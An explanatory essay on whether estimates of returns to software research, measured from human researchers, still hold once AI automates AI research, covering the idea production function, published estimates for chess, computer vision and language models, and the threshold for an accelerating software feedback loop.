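# Whether returns to AI research estimated from human researchers hold once AI does the research

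## How returns to research are estimated, and what changes when AI does the research

Returns to research are a measure economists use for how much a technology improves when people put more work into improving it. Economists have estimated them for crops, medicines, computer chips and whole economies, and they usually find that each further gain takes more work than the one before. In recent years forecasters have applied the same measure to artificial intelligence (AI) software because a better AI system, unlike a better crop, can do the research that leads to further improvements. If AI systems took over that research entirely, every improvement would enlarge the workforce behind the next one. Progress might then speed up or peter out, depending largely on the returns.

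*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. One of its background assumptions, based on research on economic growth models, is that automated research could plausibly start a runaway feedback loop. Shah and colleagues point out that such a loop would leave very little calendar time to notice a problem and react to it.

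The growth models use an estimate of the returns to research, based on data from years when people did nearly all of it. This human-era estimate could be accurate for those years and still not hold once AI does the research.

### The idea production function

Most estimates start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey the ways of fitting it to data, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, build their model of AI progress on it. Economists call it an idea production function:

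dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

A carmaker trying to cut fuel consumption gives an everyday meaning to each symbol.

- A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute (computing power) it takes to reach a fixed level of AI performance. It doubles when the same result takes half the compute, just as a car's fuel economy doubles when the same trip takes half the petrol. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, at predicting text shrank by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.
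- dA/dt is the speed at which A rises: for the car, the extra kilometres per litre gained in a year.
- R is research effort, meaning everything that goes into research in a given period. The carmaker has engineers, prototypes and a wind tunnel. An AI company has people, AI labour and compute for experiments, all combined into one quantity.
- λ (lambda) is the duplication exponent. Two teams of engineers do not find twice as many savings in a year as one team, because both will try the lighter door and both will queue for the wind tunnel. If λ were one, doubling the effort would double the speed of progress. At 0.6 it raises the speed by about 52%.
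- β (beta) is the difficulty exponent. Better tyres are a cheap way to save fuel, and once every car has them the engineers may spend years on a fraction of a per cent. If β were zero, the same team would deliver the same percentage gain every year for ever. When β is above zero, the percentage gain shrinks as A rises, so that ideas get harder to find.
- δ (delta) converts units, engineers into kilometres per litre. It also absorbs anything else that stays constant, such as the ability of the average engineer.

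The exponents in this equation are elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed, so a λ of 0.6 means that 1% more research effort makes progress about 0.6% faster at that moment. Forecasters care most about the ratio of λ to β, which they call the returns to research and write as r.

### Getting r from two growth rates

Researchers don't observe λ or β directly, but they can estimate the ratio of the two from just the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency, g_A, and research effort, g_R.

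1. Divide both sides of the equation by A. The left side becomes the growth rate of A, so g_A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β).
2. Take logarithms, which turn products into sums: ln g_A = ln δ + λ ln R − β ln A.
3. Look at how each term changes over time. The logarithm of a quantity changes at the quantity's own growth rate, and δ does not change at all, so the change in ln g_A is λ g_R − β g_A. Extra research effort pushes the pace of progress up by λ g_R, and growing difficulty drags it down by β g_A.
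4. Suppose that R and A each grow at a constant rate, a condition called balanced growth. Then g_A is not changing, push and drag are equal, and λ g_R = β g_A. Rearranged, this is g_A / g_R = λ / β = r.

r is the number of doublings of algorithmic efficiency that come with each doubling of research effort. The research group Forethought, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), defines r using cumulative effort, meaning all the work done on the problem so far. Under balanced growth, using current effort instead would give the same r, because a quantity that has long grown at a steady rate grows at the same rate as its running total.

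Erdil and colleagues call the shortcut the naive method and recommend it only for rough estimates. Cunningham and colleagues use it because algorithmic progress has historically been fairly steady, but they do not expect balanced growth to continue if AI starts to drive its own improvement. It follows from step 3 that the ratio of growth rates is below the true r when progress is speeding up, because push exceeds drag, and above it when progress is slowing. The method is therefore least reliable for the period forecasters want to know about, when AI may be driving its own improvement.

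Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Headcount is the simplest proxy for research effort, and Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, put staff growth at OpenAI at roughly 2.3-fold a year. The corresponding growth rates are ln 3, or 1.10, and ln 2.3, or 0.83, so r = 1.10/0.83, or about 1.32. Counting doublings gives the same ratio, since efficiency doubles 1.58 times a year and the workforce 1.20 times.

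The r of 1.32 is only an illustration, and the result varies considerably with the headcount growth used. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* gives yearly staff growth of 2-fold at OpenAI, 2.4-fold at Anthropic and 1.4-fold at Google DeepMind. With the same tripling of efficiency, r would be 1.6, 1.3 and 3.3 respectively. These values don't measure any single company's r, because each lab also draws on ideas from the others and from universities. Headcount also leaves out the compute that researchers used, which grew faster than staff, so including it would lower r.

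### The threshold at one

In the human era, research effort grew because companies hired people and bought machines. Algorithmic efficiency had little to do with it. Automation ties the two together, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* makes the link in one line. Let A stand for the amount of human-level research that a unit of compute can deliver, and let c be the stock of compute that runs the AI researchers. If AI does all the research, then

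R = c · A

Double the efficiency of the software and the same chips run twice as many researchers. Putting this into step 1 gives

g_A = δ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

With c fixed, the exponent λ − β determines how the growth rate changes as A rises. The growth rate rises if λ is larger than β, so progress accelerates, and falls if λ is smaller. Since r is λ divided by β, progress accelerates when r is greater than 1. This acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human researchers or compute.

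Holding compute, c, fixed isolates what software could do alone. In practice, compute is growing fast. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the yearly rise in compute spending at 4-fold for Anthropic and 3-fold for OpenAI. But new chips and data centres take time to build, and a software-only loop would not have to wait for them.

Forethought has a toy version that needs no algebra. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same hardware holds two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen. Two researchers need three months for the six papers, four researchers need four and a half months for the eighteen, and progress fizzles. Now suppose instead that each doubling takes only half as many papers again as the last, so that two papers are followed by three.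 The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months, a little over 1.1 months and so on, and the whole infinite series fits into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both versions. What matters is whether the work per doubling grows by more or less than a factor of two, because two is the factor by which each doubling enlarges the workforce. (No real process reaches infinity in eight months. Forethought expects r to fall towards zero as software nears its physical limits, wherever those are.)

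The same comparison works for the example above. With r at 1.32, each doubling of efficiency requires about 1.7 times the research effort to maintain the pace of progress. Automation doubles the effort, so progress speeds up. The size of the speedup depends on λ. If λ is 0.6, as an illustration, β is about 0.45 and each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 11%. If r is instead 0.83, the value Epoch AI estimated for the chess program Stockfish, each doubling requires 2.3 times the effort. Automation still only doubles the effort, so with the same λ, each doubling of A lowers the growth rate by about 8%.

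A rise of 11 per cent or a fall of 8 per cent adds up when it compounds with each doubling. The table shows the effect over ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, assuming that λ is 0.6 and that efficiency initially triples each year.

| r | Effort needed for each doubling, relative to the last | Change in growth rate per doubling of A | Time to a thousandfold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.32 | 1.7 times | +11% | 4 years |
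| 1.00 | 2 times | none | 6.3 years |
| 0.83 | 2.3 times | −8% | 10 years |

A modest shift in the parameter, from 1.32 to 0.83, therefore changes the forecast from accelerating progress to slowing progress. That shift is smaller than the one that came from using a different company's headcount.

Progress can be fast for a while even if r is below one. The threshold determines whether the pace keeps rising after automation, not how fast progress is at the start. The table starts all three cases at today's pace, but automation could suddenly increase research effort and make the start much faster. Forethought works through a case in which r is 0.7 and software at first doubles in a month. Each doubling then takes about 35% longer than the last, and software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

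The substitution R = cA also assumes that training and running AI models become more efficient at similar rates. Estimates of A mostly track the compute needed to train a model, but the number of AI researchers a given stock of chips can support depends on the compute needed to run one. Forethought thinks the two kinds of efficiency have improved at similar rates, which is reasonable but imprecise for such a sharp threshold. Research also needs experiments, and Epoch AI warns that the simple model overstates the case for acceleration if better software does not greatly reduce the compute those experiments need.

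While people still do part of the research, doubling A less than doubles R, so r has to exceed a higher threshold. Cunningham and colleagues account for this by multiplying r by the elasticity of research effort to algorithmic efficiency, and the product has to exceed one. Under full automation with fixed compute, that elasticity is one, so the condition is r > 1. If a one per cent gain in efficiency adds only half a per cent to research effort, r has to exceed two. By their rough calculation of September 2026, the feedback loop was still too weak to sustain an acceleration, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

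### Why one ratio cannot give both exponents

The shortcut estimates only the ratio of λ to β, called r. An r of 1.32 could come from a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.45, a λ of 0.3 and a β of 0.23, or a λ of 1 and a β of 0.76, and all three pairs fit the two growth rates perfectly. The equation has three unknowns (λ, β and the constant). Erdil and colleagues show that separating them requires at least three periods in which both the growth in A and the research effort are known, and more if the data are noisy. For most kinds of AI software, the only growth figure available is an average over several years.

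Although r alone determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, λ determines how strongly progress responds to research effort. Suppose automation multiplied research effort by ten overnight. Progress would go about twice as fast if λ were 0.3, four times as fast if it were 0.6, and ten times as fast if it were 1. Later on, each doubling of A would raise the growth rate by 5%, 11% or 18%, respectively. Forecasters who agree on r could therefore still disagree about whether society has months or years to respond.

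λ and β may not change together when AI does the research. If AI researchers duplicated each other's work more than people do, λ would fall and β could stay the same. If they were better at finding the hard ideas, β might fall while λ stayed the same. An r estimated from human researchers combines the two into a single ratio, which gives no way to adjust one for AI researchers while keeping the other.

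Ho and Whitfill note that Jones wrote the equation for economies in which the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few per cent a year. In a forecast of automated research, inputs grow by orders of magnitude within a few years, so the equation may well fit poorly.

### What differs between the two periods

The human-era estimates come from research done by people. After automation, copies of trained models would do the research, and their number would depend on chips and software instead of hiring. Each researcher could also work faster, since a model may get through a chain of thought many times faster than a person. Each generation of AI researchers may be better at research than the one before, whereas human ability changes little from one decade to the next. Human researchers gained their tools gradually, from programming libraries to coding assistants, but a better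 tool and a better AI researcher can be the same piece of software. The compute available for experiments grew severalfold a year throughout the period of measurement, but the threshold at one applies when that compute has stopped growing.

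## What the human-era estimates say and how far they agree

### Computer chips and the American economy

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from outside AI. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared the pace of improvement in several fields with the number of researchers behind it. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, a regularity known as Moore's law, but by 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

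Research effort rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, but the implied r is still high. Effort grew at ln 18 / 43, or 0.067 a year, while transistor counts grew at ln 2 / 2, or 0.35 a year. Dividing the growth rate of transistor counts by that of effort gives an r of about 5, so each doubling took only about 15% more effort than the last. Forethought cites similar values from earlier work by Tom Davidson, about 7 for computing hardware over its history and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though both may be somewhat too high.

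For the whole US economy, Bloom and colleagues found an r far below one. They measured improvement by total factor productivity, how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. They measured effort by national investment in intellectual property, divided by the earnings of male graduates to convert dollars into researchers. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.4% a year and effort by 5.2%. Assuming a λ of one, they estimated a β of 3.1, which gives an r of 0.32. At that value, each doubling of productivity takes more than eight times the effort of the last.

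Erdil and colleagues went back to the American data, estimated λ and β together, and got an r of about 0.25. They also found that productivity and the number of researchers had risen so closely together (correlation 0.974) that 67 years of data carried about as much information on the separate exponents as three unrelated years would. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that extra researchers had made no difference to productivity. If λ were zero, a link at least as strong as the one in the data would still appear about 13% of the time.

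The estimate of r is fairly precise if one assumes that research drives productivity, but the American data alone provide little evidence for that assumption. Guzey and colleagues argued in 2021 that the findings of Bloom and colleagues, particularly on Moore's law, depended on how they measured research effort. Erdil and colleagues think their own result strengthens that criticism.

### Chess, where the data are best

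The open-source chess engine Stockfish has an unusually detailed record, for software, of how fast it improved. Its developers estimate how many rating points each new version gains, and they know how many points the engine gains from a given increase in computing time. Erdil and colleagues used the gains from computing time to convert the gains from new versions into algorithmic efficiency, which gave them 255 measurements over about a decade. They measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran each day on Fishtest, the platform for trying out proposed changes.

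The fit gave a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of 0.83 (standard error 0.15). This estimate of r is only a little over one standard error below the threshold of one, so the chess data do not establish whether the true value is above or below it. They do give some evidence that effort matters at all, since if λ were zero, a link this strong would appear only about 0.4% of the time.

The chess data also test the shortcut of estimating r by dividing efficiency growth by effort growth. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so the shortcut gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. The fitted exponents explain the gap. Growing effort raised the pace of progress by 0.39 × 23%, or 9% a year, while growing difficulty lowered it by 0.48 × 55%, or 26%. On this model, Stockfish was far from balanced growth. It was still benefiting from early gains, and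 its progress was slowing even as the number of tests rose.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the chess record. First, efficiency jumped in 2020 when the developers added a small neural network to judge positions, and a single jump that large can distort a fitted curve. Second, progress may affect effort, because volunteers may run more tests when the engine looks promising. Erdil and colleagues looked for a way to separate cause from effect but did not find one.

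### Estimates from a single growth rate

For other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over several years. They covered four fields:

- computer vision, where the compute needed to train a model to a given accuracy halved every 9 months;
- reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and where the practice needed to reach a given score on Atari games halved every 11 months;
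- SAT solvers, programs that work out whether a logical formula can be true, which doubled in efficiency every 2 years;
- linear programming, a method of finding the best plan under fixed constraints, which took 6.3 years to double.

For effort they counted the people who had published papers on each subject in OpenAlex, a database of research papers.

Because there is so little data, the estimates use Bayesian inference. They start from a deliberately vague prior belief that r has a 90% chance of lying between 0.03 and 37, then give more weight to values that make the observed growth more likely. The median estimates of r range from 1.08 for linear programming to 3.54 for SAT solvers.

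These medians are close to the shortcut estimate, the simple ratio of growth rates. In computer vision, the ratio is 1.45 and the Bayesian median is 1.44. In all four fields, the median lies between the ratio and one, the median of the prior. This closeness is worrying because the same ratio was too high by a factor of three in chess. If progress in these fields had slowed, a single average would not show it. Epoch AI therefore gives the chess result more weight than the other four, which have higher medians.

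The highest value, for SAT solvers, has the weakest support. Erdil and colleagues derived its two-year doubling time by combining the usual two years for Moore's law with a statement in another paper's abstract that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

Forethought started from these results and added a rough figure for algorithms of every kind. The median class of algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by around 7% a year, so r would be about 4. Forethought then argued that the estimates leave out two kinds of progress, either of which might double r. Developers also improve a model after its main training, by fine-tuning it or connecting it to tools, and new models do things that older ones could not do at all. Its best guess, a judgement based on all this evidence, was that r lies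 between 1 and 4, but it gave no probability for that range. It lowered the guess to between 0.5 and 2 to account for hardware staying fixed.

Ho and Whitfill applied the Bayesian method to language models, the systems most likely to do automated research. They counted papers on natural language processing that used deep learning. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists their estimate for language models as 1.89 (range 1.07 to 3.21) and their new estimate for computer vision as 1.26 (range 0.73 to 2.09). The language model estimate is the only one from modern AI whose whole range lies above one.

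Ho and Whitfill also made an estimate without using papers. They measured research effort by combining the growth of OpenAI's staff and compute after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In logarithms, staff grew by 0.85 a year and compute spending by 1.3. They weighted compute at two thirds, roughly its share of the research budget, assuming that companies in a competitive market spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes. Research effort then grew by about 1.15 a year and efficiency by 1.1, so r is about 0.96. Counting staff alone would have given 1.29.

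The table collects the estimates. Intervals are 90% ranges unless the cell gives a standard error.

| Source | Field | Proxy for effort | Method | r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues | US economy | research spending divided by wages | fall in research productivity, with λ set to one | 0.32 | |
| Erdil and colleagues | US economy | same data | maximum likelihood | 0.25 | standard error 0.06, if λ is above zero |
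| Erdil and colleagues | chess | tests per day | maximum likelihood | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer vision | authors | Bayesian | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Erdil and colleagues | reinforcement learning | authors | Bayesian | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers | authors | Bayesian | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Erdil and colleagues | linear programming | authors | Bayesian | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
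| Forethought | AI software | mostly numbers of researchers | judgement | 1 to 4 | no stated probability |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | papers | Bayesian | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | papers | Bayesian | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models at OpenAI | staff and compute | ratio of growth rates | 0.96 | |

The estimates in these rows are less independent than they look. Forethought's range builds on the results of Erdil and colleagues, and Ho and Whitfill reused Erdil and colleagues' method. A later Forethought paper by Davidson and Houlden, which puts r at 1.2 after adjustments, also starts from the computer vision record. Several of the values just above one therefore share a source and would all change if that record turned out to be wrong.

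### What counts as research effort

A proxy for effort can capture only part of the work, as long as that share stays constant. If published papers always reflected a tenth of the research, their number would grow at the same rate as the research, and the estimate of r would be correct. A share that changed over time would distort the estimate.

The estimate of r can change depending on which researchers are counted. For chess, one could count only the people who work on the leading engines or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. Erdil and colleagues point out that the narrow count often grows much faster in a young field because it starts from almost nothing, and this faster growth lowers the estimate of r.

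Ideas also come from outside whatever group of researchers an estimate counts. The Transformer, the design behind most language models, uses residual connections, which let information skip over layers of a network and owe much to computer vision. A count of language papers misses that computer vision work. Ho and Whitfill think that staff and compute probably grew more slowly in universities than in AI companies, so adding universities to the count for OpenAI would show slower growth in effort and raise r. But they also note that nobody may know whether an academic idea works at the scale of the largest models, which is a reason to leave outsiders out.

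Bloom and colleagues ran into this problem too. They considered including the price of light, which has fallen enormously, but could not find a research series to match, because generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed and each came from a different line of research. They published the cases where they were most confident in the match, so the fields with published values of r may not be typical of technology as a whole.

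The estimates also depend on how much each researcher contributes. When a field expands quickly, the people it hires last may be less able than those already there. Headcount would then grow faster than effective effort, and the estimate of r would be too low. Better tools have the opposite effect because they let each researcher do more. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public repository for Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, and used language models to estimate how long each contribution would have taken without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of unassisted work on 8% of their working days, up from 2% a year earlier.

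That figure is an upper bound on the time saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less or built something else. But if each engineer gets more done every year, effort is growing faster than headcount, and any r based on headcount is too high.

Errors in measuring effort therefore bias the estimates both upward and downward. These biases may not cancel, so the middle of the published values is not necessarily accurate.

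### How fast software has improved

The numerator of r is at least as uncertain. Epoch AI researchers compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, according to Tadepalli's summary. That is a 2.7-fold improvement a year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. If staff grows at OpenAI's rate, the central estimate gives an r of about 1.2 and the interval gives a range of 0.7 to 2.2, so uncertainty about this input alone can move r across the threshold.

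Other ways of measuring progress widen the gap. Forethought cites an informal analysis in which the cost of running a language model of given ability halved every 3.6 months, or fell about tenfold a year. Some of that drop came from cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. Forethought chose a doubling time of six months as a compromise between this figure and the slower one for training.

Tadepalli reports that, excluding hardware gains, the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science fell 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold. He also lists a rate of only about 9% a year, which excludes all improvements that help mainly at large scale.

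Estimates of the rate of progress can differ considerably even for a single task. OpenAI found that the compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed accuracy halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. Epoch AI estimated a halving time of 9 months for image classification between 2012 and 2022, and Erdil and colleagues used that figure. With OpenAI's slower rate and the same growth in the number of authors, the ratio they calculated for computer vision would fall from 1.45 to about 0.8.

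Part of the reason is that measured efficiency depends on the problem and the benchmark. An algorithm may save a great deal of compute on a large problem and almost none on a small one. The compute needed to pass a narrow benchmark may fall sharply while the amount needed for a broader one hardly changes. The estimates in the table also measure efficiency in different ways: computing time for chess, training compute for computer vision and language models, and the amount of practice for reinforcement learning.

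Ho and Whitfill also assume that language models improved at a constant rate, which they consider plausible but weakly supported. Progress may have sped up with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The shortcut underestimates r when progress is speeding up, so their figure of 0.96 for OpenAI could be too low.

### Whether r holds steady among human researchers

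How quickly ideas get harder to find depends on the technology, so r is not constant even across research done by people. The estimates for chips and for the US economy differ by a factor of more than 15, and no plausible error in counting researchers would explain a gap that wide.

It is less clear whether r differs within software. The medians range from 0.83 to 3.54, but the intervals are wide. An r of 1.1 falls inside every 90% interval for software in the table except the one for SAT solvers, and within two standard errors of the chess estimate. The evidence is therefore consistent with most software sharing one value, with the spread in estimates coming from poor measurement. It is equally consistent with real differences, in which case r might be well above one for language models and below one for chess engines. Measuring more fields in the same way would not help much if each still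 provided only a single growth rate.

The computer vision estimates give some idea of how much the choice of proxy matters when little else changes. Erdil and colleagues counted authors and got 1.44, while Ho and Whitfill counted papers and got 1.26. That difference is small compared with either estimate's interval. The two estimates for language models are further apart, at 1.89 from papers and 0.96 from OpenAI's staff and compute. The OpenAI figures cover only the years since late 2022, so r might have fallen over time. But the proxy also changed, and these two numbers alone can't show which change was responsible.

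Comparing earlier with later years inside one field would be a more direct test. None of the AI estimates does this, because an average rate for a whole decade cannot show whether r changed between its start and end. The closest is a test on chess, in which Erdil and colleagues fitted their model to the first 80% of the Stockfish record and checked it on the remaining 20%. The later data were about 16 times as likely under the version in which effort mattered as under a version in which it did not, so the link between effort and progress held in years outside the fit. However, they did not re-estimate r for those years, and they had chosen the cut-off so that the 2020 jump fell in the first part. With an earlier cut-off, the result would have depended mostly on which version happened to allow for a jump.

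For hardware, r may have fallen, from Davidson's historical figure of about 7 to about 5 for recent graphics chips. The evidence is weak because the two figures describe different products.

A forecaster who applies a single value to automated research is thus relying on a stability that nobody has shown for human research. Most of the intervals include values both above and below one, including the interval for Tadepalli's own estimate of 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). Whether the forecast is for acceleration or slowdown can therefore depend on measurement error, even before accounting for any change in the researchers. The published intervals are also too narrow for forecasting, because each is valid only if the equation is right and the chosen proxy tracks effort.

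Each value of r also depends on how research effort is defined. The estimates of 1.29 and 0.96 cover the same company over the same years and differ only in whether effort includes compute. The 1.29 estimate counts only staff, so growing compute may have helped to produce some of the progress attributed to them. The 0.96 estimate puts two thirds of the weight on compute, so effort by this measure does not double when software becomes twice as efficient. Applying the simple condition r > 1 to either number requires a further assumption about what AI researchers can do with a fixed stock of chips.

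## The view that the estimates carry over

The simplest way to forecast automated research is to take a value of r estimated from human researchers and correct it where AI researchers clearly differ from people. Cunningham and colleagues take the returns to research from past data in this way, as do Davidson and Houlden (2025) in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which forecasts what would follow full automation.

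The case for carrying the estimates over is that λ and β depend more on the research itself than on who does it. Using AI researchers would then change the amount of research effort, but not how much a given amount of effort achieves.

### Difficulty as a property of the problem

Kernels are the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels running at 50% efficiency, which can improve by at most a factor of two. Once someone has found that improvement, the next researcher, human or AI, has to look elsewhere. If most software progress works like this, β measures how fast good opportunities run out, and AI researchers would face the same β as people.

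Software as a whole has a limit too, where r would be zero whoever did the research. Ideas have also become harder to find in fields with little in common. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists computer hardware, agriculture and drug development as examples. Chip designers and plant breeders have different training and tools, which suggests that the cause is more general than the habits of one profession.

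But people did the research in all those fields, and part of the difficulty might come from the researchers themselves, for example from the years each newcomer spends learning what others have discovered. And a limit implies only that r will eventually reach zero, so how fast it falls could still depend on who does the research.

### Counting AI researchers as people

The human-era exponents describe what happens when research labour grows. To apply them to AI, a forecaster has to work out how much research labour a stock of AI systems provides.

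Chan and colleagues make a rough estimate of how many AI researchers OpenAI could run. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the figure for tokens per working day is off by a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as human experts would cost about as much to run as today's models.

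Davidson and Houlden avoid the count by assuming a starting point in which AI replaces each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. If a later, smarter model speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies would, they count the improvement as one doubling.

This unit works for any AI system, however unlike a person, because it depends only on the system's effect on research. Its drawback is that someone must work out how many extra copies a smarter model is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to gains in capability, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

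### Steady progress and the lack of a better number

AI labs grew severalfold and changed their methods while humans did the research. Chan and colleagues describe a shift in fields such as mathematics and coding, from training on internet text and expert demonstrations towards letting models practise on problems with checkable answers. Algorithmic progress stayed fairly steady despite these changes, which is why Cunningham and colleagues use the ratio of growth rates. Since the estimated relationship has held through several changes in how people do research, it might also hold once AI does the research.

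The steady pace is weak support for this view. It fits constant exponents, but it also fits a falling λ offset by faster hiring. The changes were also small compared with a switch to AI researchers, since people still did the research throughout.

A more persuasive argument is that a forecaster who rejects the historical ratio still needs a number and would have to make one up. A measured ratio at least gives others a starting point they can correct one step at a time.

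### One quantity for all research effort

Each of these arguments relies on the assumption that human researchers, AI researchers and experiment compute combine into a single quantity, R, and that R is the only input to algorithmic improvement. Cunningham and colleagues state this assumption openly, and adopt it because it lets them use historical data on human inputs to estimate the effect of AI inputs.

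In symbols, let L be human researchers, K the AI workforce and E experiment compute. The assumption is that

dA/dt = f(R, A), where R = R(L, K, E)

The effect of one more human researcher is then the effect of R on progress multiplied by that person's contribution to R, and the same holds for one more AI researcher. Dividing the second by the first, the effect of R cancels:

(effect of one more AI researcher) / (effect of one more human) = (∂R/∂K) / (∂R/∂L)

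A does not appear on the right-hand side, so the rate at which AI researchers can replace people can't depend on which improvements remain to be found. If ten copies of a model match one engineer while many easy improvements remain, the assumption requires ten copies of that same model to match one engineer when only hard ones are left.

That rules out an AI that is excellent at easy fixes and useless at hard ones, as well as one whose advantage over people grows as problems get harder. It also gives every mix of researchers the same λ and β, so a million AI researchers would duplicate each other's work as much as a human workforce with the same R.

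An extra AI researcher may still add almost nothing to R if AI researchers become abundant while compute for experiments stays scarce. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by measuring separately how strongly research effort responds to better AI, and they carry over only the effect of R on A from the past.

Another model in the same paper allows for something the assumption leaves out, that AI may improve only some parts of training. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts the compute for that process by 90%, total compute falls to 55% of what it was, so A rises about 1.8-fold. Even if the process no longer needed any compute, A would only double. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. They think it very likely that AI will help more with some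 parts of training than with others.

So they calibrate with an assumption they expect to be false to some degree. They defend this on practical grounds, because how people, AI and compute combine depends on how humans and AI differ and on what extra intelligence adds, and they consider both poorly understood.

### From 1.4 to 1.2 in five steps

Davidson and Houlden also use a single R, but they spell out how labour and compute make it up:

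R = L^α · E^(1−α)

Here L is all the thinking that goes into research, whether people or AI systems do it. Their middle value for α is 0.5, so doubling L with experiment compute fixed raises R by about 41%. After full automation, L grows in proportion to the quality of the software, and progress accelerates if λα is greater than β. They define r as λα/β, so the threshold is still one, but this r counts only the returns to labour rather than to all inputs.

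They start from Erdil and colleagues' estimate for computer vision, which they consider the best data available, and adjust it for the ways automated research would differ.

| Adjustment | Change | r afterwards | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figure for computer vision | | 1.4 | data |
| Efficient training also gives more capable models | × 2 | 2.8 | partly data |
| Developers improve models after the main training | × 1.45 | 4 | judgement |
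| Experiment compute stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 | judgement |
| Hardware stays at one scale | × 9/16 | 1.7 | data |
| Returns worsen before full automation | − 0.5 | 1.2 | mostly judgement |

The doubling for capability has two parts. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train a model as if it had twice the compute, and the better model does more research per unit of compute. Going by known scaling laws, the company can also run a model of the old quality with about 30% less compute, which is worth half a doubling of the workforce. The combined effect is about 1.7 doublings based on small machine-learning experiments and about 2.5 based on studies of human productivity. Davidson and Houlden give the experiments more weight and settle on 2.

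The increase for improvements made after the main training is a compromise that isn't based on measurement. Such improvements could help a great deal, but they might run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

The next two reductions deal with compute. Labs used to run more experiments of a given size every year, but in the scenario they can't. Davidson and Houlden reduce r by only a quarter for this, because they think the most important experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs, and growing compute never let labs run more of those. Researchers also used to get larger machines, which made new methods worth trying. To remove that advantage, Davidson and Houlden replace the 9-month halving time for image classification with OpenAI's 16 months, which comes from holding performance fixed. Neither measured figure shows progress at a fixed scale of hardware, since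 the compute needed to reach a fixed performance shrinks over time. Davidson and Houlden note that progress at a truly fixed scale might be slightly faster than OpenAI's figure implies.

The last step assumes that software is about ten orders of magnitude from its limit and that r falls linearly to zero as software approaches that limit. Three orders of magnitude of progress before 2030 would then reduce r from 1.7 to about 1.2.

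The final 1.2 is close to the original 1.4 only because large corrections cancel. The upward steps nearly triple r, and the downward ones cut the result by about 70%. Small changes that the evidence allows would shift r noticeably. It would end at about 1.0 if the capability step were 1.7, as in the machine-learning experiments, and at about 1.5 if the step were 2.5. The step for later improvements is pure judgement, and leaving it out would lower r to about 0.8.

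Davidson and Houlden check their answer by ignoring capability and counting only the savings that let a company run more copies. They cut 1.4 to about 1, because a gain in training efficiency doesn't fully carry over to running costs, then raise it to between 1 and 2 to account for other ways of making models cheaper to run. They conclude that r is still fairly likely to be above 1. But they leave out the three downward steps at the bottom of the table. If those apply equally to savings in running costs, the range becomes 0.3 to 0.6, which implies a slowdown.

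### Where the 60% comes from

To express their uncertainty, Davidson and Houlden let r range from 0.4 to 3.6, which is a third of 1.2 to three times 1.2. They spread probability evenly over the logarithm of r, so r is as likely to fall between 0.5 and 1 as between 1 and 2. This gives a 58% chance (ln 3.6 / ln 9) that r is above one, which they round to about 60%.

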